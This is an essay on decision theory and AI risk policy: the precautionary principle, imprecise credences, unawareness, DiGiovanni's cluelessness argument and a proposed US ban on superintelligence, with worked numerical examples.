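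The rule can justify waiting to learn more. Suppose deploying has an expected utility of 1 today, and the government expects a year of research to change that to either 21 or −19, with equal probability. The average is still 1, but a government that waits can deploy if the figure is 21 and hold back, for a utility of 0, if it is −19. Waiting is then worth 10.5, minus the utility lost through a year's delay. This is a much better argument for a pause than a general feeling that caution is good. It works only if the research is likely to be informative and the government would act on the result either way.

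Preference Awareness Reflection does not apply if people's basic values will change along with their awareness. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that planetary geoengineering might change the global community in this way. AI might too. If people who had lived with advanced AI for 20 years were glad of it, that could be because it had changed what they wanted. Their expected approval would then be a poor reason to deploy it today. A few years of research during a pause would probably change people's values less, so the government has more reason to defer to the preferences it expects to have at the end of the pause.

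### Vredenburgh's problem of scope

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that precaution gives a clear answer about AI. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) takes the principle to be, roughly, that decision-makers should not choose a policy with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. One more AI system adds very little risk, so a government that considers each system separately will never find enough risk to call for caution, though it may well do so if it considers all the systems together. The principle doesn't specify which scope to use. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose one that doesn't lead to a ban, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

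She cites Steele's 2006 paper only when she mentions the hope that European politicians might use the precautionary principle to ban powerful AI. She criticises a version of the principle that is a decision rule with a threshold, which is the kind of reading Steele argued against.

This matters because the threshold causes much of the problem. Suppose each of 100 AI systems has a benefit of 5 and an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with a utility of −10,000. A rule that ignores risks below 1% would allow every system, although together they carry a risk of about 9.5%. Expected utility calculations include these small risks. Each system has an expected loss of 10, twice its benefit, and the whole series has an expected loss of about 950 against a benefit of 500. The government should therefore reject the systems whether it considers them one at a time or all together.

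Vredenburgh's other, harder kind of case draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It involves risks that accumulate as AI spreads through connected institutions and gradually makes them fragile, much as happened to banks before the financial crisis. The hundredth system might be dangerous only because of the 99 before it. Adding up each system's risk separately would then be misleading, and the government would have to consider how each decision affects later ones.

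Vredenburgh was discussing a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might survive AI. They reply that each year of development embeds AI more deeply in society and makes it harder to stop, so a decision-maker should count that effect as part of the risk of continuing. They also think the accumulated risk must at some point exceed what the principle allows, even if nobody can tell exactly when. They agree with Vredenburgh that politicians may not act on this. They don't cite Steele in their reply.

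Steele's advice to compare feasible alternatives also helps with scope. A company deciding whether to release one model cannot choose what the rest of the industry does. A legislature can set policy for every model developed in its own country, though not in others, so it has no good reason to consider those models only one at a time.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one such policy, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the US Congress in September 2026. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would pause advanced AI development, outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

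Steele's framing questions apply fairly directly to a pause. Carrying on as before is only one of the alternatives. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Legislators could also require outside testing before each release, or seek an agreement with other countries first. If the table had a row for a narrower ban, with a value of 8 in the foreseen cases and −30 in the catch-all, the ban would have an expected utility of 4.2, higher than either deploying or waiting. Comparing a full pause only with doing nothing would leave out this option.

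The pause also has uncertain outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues argue that a ban on AI development in Europe alone would do little to reduce the total harm, because the United States and China would continue. They add that countries without a ban could expect faster economic growth, which would tempt others to drop theirs. An American pause would stop more of the leading companies, but the same temptation would remain, and the lead could pass to developers whom Congress can't regulate. The pause might also delay medical advances and keep safety researchers from studying the systems they are worried about. These risks belong in the first column because they are foreseen, and legislators still have to put something in the second.

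Legislators also have to decide who must prove what before the pause can end. If developers must prove that advanced AI is safe, the pause may never end, because nobody can rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. If supporters of the pause must prove that AI is dangerous, those unforeseen dangers will be ignored. Steele's principle appeals to the ideal of sustainable development, which is usually understood as meeting the needs of people today without sacrificing those of future generations, and both sides can argue that this ideal supports them. Legislators could instead specify in advance which test results would end the pause, and accept that some risk from unforeseen dangers will remain.

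## Do expected-value arguments for reducing AI risk survive unawareness and imprecise probabilities?

The calculation about deploying or waiting covered one government's choice. Many people who work on AI risk rely on a much larger calculation, which counts everyone who might ever live. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and a research project lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. In expectation, the project saves a million future lives. These figures are invented, but longtermists usually reason this way. They argue that the future could be so big that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs a large and certain benefit today.

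Steele's article in The Conversation describes a similar gamble that doesn't involve AI. She asks whether a 1% chance of helping a trillion people in the future is better than certainly helping a billion people now. The expected number of people helped is 10 billion for the gamble, ten times the number for the certain option. Steele thinks many people would see taking the gamble as gambling with lives, and she raises two questions about their reaction.

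Steele first asks how averse to risk people should be when lives are at stake. She suggests also considering gambles with better odds that involve only people alive today. For example, it seems right for a rescue team to pass up the certain rescue of ten people for a 90% chance of saving a hundred. The article leaves the question open, but anyone who accepts the argument against risk aversion in Steele's later lecture needs a reason other than risk aversion to turn down the trillion-person gamble.

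The second question, about the authority of predictions, may supply one. The gamble has the higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 0.1%. If the evidence supports only a range from 0.01% to 1%, the expected number of people helped is anywhere from 100 million to 10 billion, which could be more or less than the billion it is compared with.

Preventing extinction also differs from helping people who will exist anyway. Some philosophers deny that adding happy lives makes the world better, and some of them conclude that longtermism is overblown. Steele replies that the implications of their view are less simple than they might wish, and that longtermists worry about more than extinction. A permanent tyranny, for example, would harm the people living under it. She also thinks critics go too far when they give up on optimising altogether, and would prefer them to ask how changing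 their assumptions would change the best option.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose a government can pay 5 to remove a risk of losing 100, and the probability of the loss, given the evidence, is somewhere between 1% and 30%. If it doesn't pay, its expected loss is between 1 and 30. Paying is better if the probability is above 5%, but the range includes values both above and below 5%.

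One rule is to prefer an option only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. This rule doesn't settle the choice here, because keeping the money is better at 1% and paying is better at 30%. Another rule, called gamma-maximin, is to choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. The worst expected value is a loss of 30 without the payment and a loss of 5 with it, so under this rule the government should pay.

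Gamma-maximin supports paying to reduce AI risk in this example, where the payment is certain to work. But if the payment might backfire, so that the risk after paying is between 0.5% and 32%, the worst expected loss is 37 with the payment and 30 without it. Under gamma-maximin, the government should then not pay.

Gamma-maximin can also make people pay to avoid evidence, as Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who has precise credences and maximises expected utility. Bradley and Steele ask whether this also holds for imprecise credences.

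In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin will decide which urn a marble is drawn from. You can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Each marble is equally likely to be drawn, so your credence in black is exactly 0.5 and the bet has an expected value of 1.

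Now someone offers to tell you which urn the coin picked. You know nothing about the contents of either urn, so learning which one it was would widen your credence in black from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation. The expected value of the bet could then be anything from −1 to 3. Under gamma-maximin, you would refuse the bet and get nothing, but without the information you would have taken it. You should therefore be willing to pay anything less than 1 not to be told. Similarly, a government using this rule might pay to avoid seeing the results of an AI safety study.

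Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better across the whole range of probabilities. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes allows them to. They add that, according to earlier work, no other rule for imprecise credences does better in this respect. In the example with the certain remedy, the rule lets the government pay or not.

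Another response would be to prevent dilation. Bradley and Steele explore two ways to do this in their 2013 paper, *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*. One is to change how people update imprecise credences, and the other is to disallow the credences that lead to dilation. They hold in the 2016 paper that dilation is not a good reason to abandon the standard way of updating.

A more radical solution is to require precise credences. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people always have them. To see the difficulty he raises, suppose your credence in some claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet loses you $10 if the claim is true and wins you $15 if it is false. A second bet wins you $15 if the claim is true and loses you $10 if it is false. Each bet has a positive expected value for some credences in your range and a negative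 one for others, so a permissive rule seems to let you refuse both, even though taking both guarantees you $5.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes principles of rationality that are too strong. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also finds a gap in Elga's argument. If these replies succeed, a person may rationally have a range of credences, though it doesn't follow that anyone has to.

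### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about the foundations of effective altruism, published a series of essays in 2025 arguing that unawareness leaves the overall value of work on AI risk indeterminate. He is addressing people who want to do what is best for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. His summary, *Cluelessness*, sets the argument out in roughly three steps:

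1. To justify preferring one action to another on these impartial grounds, a person has to argue that it has better expected consequences, in a broad sense.
2. If she understands the possible consequences only very coarsely, she should not force them into a single expected value. She should use a range, and if the range is too wide, neither action is better than the other.
3. For any two actions, people's understanding of the consequences is in fact that coarse.

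DiGiovanni thinks nothing in the person's evidence or principles of reasoning narrows the range any further, so the range is not a set of guesses at a hidden true value. A small improvement to one project is therefore unlikely to change his conclusion. If the difference in value between two projects ranges from −50 to 50, adding a benefit of 1 to one of them makes the range −49 to 51, which still doesn't determine which project is better. If the two projects were exactly equal in value, the same benefit would make one of them better.

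His example for the third step is someone deciding whether to work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. The work might prevent AI from taking over, but it might also speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or draw people away from more useful research. If it affects competition between developers, it could contribute to a war. Even if the work succeeds, its value over the very long run is hard to judge, because that depends on whether people would use the future better than the AI systems that might have replaced them. There may also be effects he hasn't thought of.

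DiGiovanni does not extend this to everyday decisions. Someone eating a sandwich can ignore the possibility of an unknown catastrophe, because she understands fairly well how sandwiches affect people and has eaten many before. Nobody has a comparable record of improving the whole future. He also points to past surprises. For example, early campaigners who warned about advanced AI may have helped inspire the founding of the companies now building it.

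He thinks that impartial concern for everyone gives people no more reason to do nothing than to work on AI risk, and that they can still act on other moral reasons, such as obligations to those close to them.

The philosopher Joe Roussos raised the problem of unawareness for longtermists in slides for an Oxford workshop in June 2021. Steele and Stefánsson thank him in their book for discussing its subject with them. A later forum essay on longtermism uses the term "determinative unawareness" for cases in which unknown outcomes determine whether an action is good or bad overall. In its example, a donor considering a campaign for solar geoengineering may have a good idea of the effects on the climate this century, but the campaign's value over the very long run could depend on wars or political changes that she can't foresee.

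DiGiovanni lists *Beyond Uncertainty* in his references, but the essay on geoengineering uses it much more. The essay cites the book in arguing that the donor can't assume unknown benefits and harms will cancel out. The history of technology gives her some reason to expect more unforeseen harms, but she may also be biased towards noticing reasons not to act, and she doesn't know how to weigh these considerations. According to the essay, Steele and Stefánsson present induction from similar past decisions as a reliable way to value the catch-all. In the book, they are more cautious and don't promise that such judgements will be accurate.

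### The catch-all and Elga's argument as replies

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two of the best-known defenders of longtermism, think a person can handle unawareness much like ordinary uncertainty. She can include a catch-all in the calculation for possibilities she hasn't thought of, then choose as usual. She might choose differently if she knew more, but that is true of any decision under uncertainty. Critics answer that this doesn't explain how to give the catch-all a value that isn't arbitrary.

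A donor needs to know only the difference the catch-all makes between her options. Steele and Stefánsson point out that someone choosing a pension can ignore a meteorite that would kill everyone, because it would make every investment equally worthless. The donor could likewise ignore unforeseen future effects if they were the same whether or not she funded AI safety research. DiGiovanni denies that she can assume this. In *Cluelessness*, he argues that not knowing whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall is no reason to treat the good and bad ones as exactly balanced. Discovering one new consequence should also change what a person expects of those still unknown, which would upset the balance.

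Elga's argument offers a quicker way to reject the argument from unawareness. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as his paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, recommends the paper and dismisses the argument from unawareness because it relies on imprecise credences. If Elga is right, that is a good objection. Bradley and Steele's reply to him therefore helps DiGiovanni, although they were not writing about AI or longtermism.

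In a question session with DiGiovanni, *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip* (2026), one participant doubted that early warnings about AI had ever seemed robustly good, and guessed that most of the people involved had thought the warnings could easily do either good or harm. If so, the episode is weaker evidence that confident judgements get overturned, but it hardly shows that people can predict such effects.

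### A simulation of clueless agents

The forum held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026 to discuss DiGiovanni's argument. One entry in the related competition, *The Learning Trap* (2026), tests how simulated agents fare under different rules. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. The forum user dan.pandori chose the line of criticism, reproduced the results and posted the essay in July.

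In the first simulation, an agent chooses repeatedly among ten projects and a safe option worth 0. About half the projects are harmful, and the agent gets noisy feedback on each one it tries. There were 300 runs of 500 steps each:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Has a single prior for each project and updates it | about 661 |
| Imprecise, picks freely | Chooses at random among options its range doesn't exclude | about 670 |
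| Imprecise, cautious | Takes the safe option unless a project's worst expectation is above 0 | 0 |

The cautious agent never tried anything because its ranges were too wide for it to act, and without acting it could not narrow them. The agent that picked freely started with the same ranges, but it learned from its choices and eventually excluded all but one option. Imprecise credences therefore did not hurt its performance, and the difference between 661 and 670 could be due to chance.

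This is a problem for anyone who treats a wide range as a reason not to act. DiGiovanni answered that he had never recommended inaction. The simulation also depends on feedback, which nobody gets from the distant future. In the second simulation, which has a single choice, balanced evidence and no feedback, precise best guesses did no better than a coin toss. The essay accepts that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

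In the third model, which concerns exploration, an agent can stay in a familiar domain that yields 1 per step or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability *p*, the new domain yields 2 per step. Otherwise the agent suffers a single loss of 50 and returns to the familiar domain. Exploring is better if *p* is above 0.84 when there are 10 steps, or above 0.09 when there are 500. An agent whose range for *p* runs from 0.15 to 0.9 should explore if it has 500 steps, because its whole range is above 0.09.

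DiGiovanni also objected that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could change whether an action is good or bad overall, and that people don't know how much time they have to benefit from what they learn. The model's figures support the second objection. With 250 steps, the threshold is 0.17, which falls inside the agent's range, so the model no longer gives a verdict. It needs about 290 steps to give one.

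The model also fits AI risk poorly because its agent always survives a bad discovery. If entering a harmful domain instead ended everything, with no further loss, the agent would be risking 1 per step for the rest of its life for a chance to gain another 1 per step. Exploring would then be better only if *p* were above a half, however many steps the agent had. The argument for learning by doing is therefore much stronger for safety research, where most mistakes are survivable, than for deploying a system that might be uncontrollable.

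dan.pandori replied that the remaining disagreement was largely empirical. In his view, success at predicting the near future is some evidence that people can predict further ahead, and he thinks DiGiovanni doubts this.

### Does unawareness require imprecise credences?

Steele and Stefánsson hold that people who expect their awareness to grow can still maximise expected utility. In their example, someone goes to a film festival partly to discover unknown genres. That person can compare going with staying at home, even though they can't describe what they hope to find. Steele and Stefánsson think the same is true of solar geoengineering, though it is a more extreme case.

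They also consider the view that unawareness often makes uncertainty too severe for precise credences. They have "some sympathy" with it, but think it would be "very surprising indeed" if rationality required imprecise credences whenever people become more aware or expect to. If rationality merely permits imprecise credences, their model still works as an idealisation for people who happen to have precise ones.

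They disagree with DiGiovanni on this point. His argument needs more than the claim that imprecision is permissible. If a donor may rationally settle on a precise figure, and that figure favours AI safety research, she has a reason to fund it. Another donor with the same evidence could have a range so wide that she finds no reason either way, and neither would be making a mistake. DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to both donors only if the first donor's precision is unjustified.

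DiGiovanni's reason is that her figure would be arbitrary. Several values fit her evidence equally well, including some that make the research look harmful, and she has no basis for choosing among them. One objection is that the ends of a range are arbitrary too. He agrees, but thinks some vagueness is unavoidable and that a single number adds unnecessary arbitrariness.

Whether an arbitrary credence is irrational depends on what rationality demands of credences besides obeying the laws of probability. Steele and Stefánsson say there may be no further substantial demands on a person's credences at a given time, and leave the question open. If there are none, an arbitrary credence can be rational, but so can the belief that the moon is made of green cheese, provided the person's other beliefs are consistent with it. The fact that an estimate of AI risk was rational in this sense would then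 be little reason to accept it.

None of Steele's papers on imprecise credences settles this, because they argue that such credences are permitted, not that they are required. Awareness Reflection doesn't settle it either, because a person as clueless as DiGiovanni describes can't say how likely she is to end up with each later credence. Calling the requirement surprising is not an argument against it, so DiGiovanni's second step remains open.

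Even if DiGiovanni is right about this, the ranges have to be wide enough to leave the choice unsettled. Steele and Stefánsson allow that an estimate of expected utility under unawareness may be rough or imprecise. A project whose value ranges from 2 to 6 is still better than doing nothing. In the deploy-or-wait example, the answer changed when the value of deploying in the catch-all passed −64, so a range from −100 to −70 would still favour waiting, while one from −100 to −40 would not settle the choice. DiGiovanni's third step claims that when the whole future is at stake, the ranges are nearly always too wide to settle it.

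People can avoid much of that problem by counting less of the future. About 8 billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of extinction in their lifetimes by one in a million would prevent about 8,000 deaths in expectation. That may be enough to justify an inexpensive project, and it doesn't depend on what happens in a million years. Jesse Clifton has defended a more general version of this approach, called bracketing, in which people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and compare their options on the rest. Critics object that people can divide up the consequences in many ways, and that different divisions can favour different options.

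The smaller argument still needs evidence that the project would lower the risk. If the project could also raise the risk by one in a million, such as by speeding up AI development, its expected effect would range from 8,000 deaths prevented to 8,000 caused. Researchers can investigate the project's effect within a few years by checking whether companies used the work to make their systems safer or just to release them sooner.
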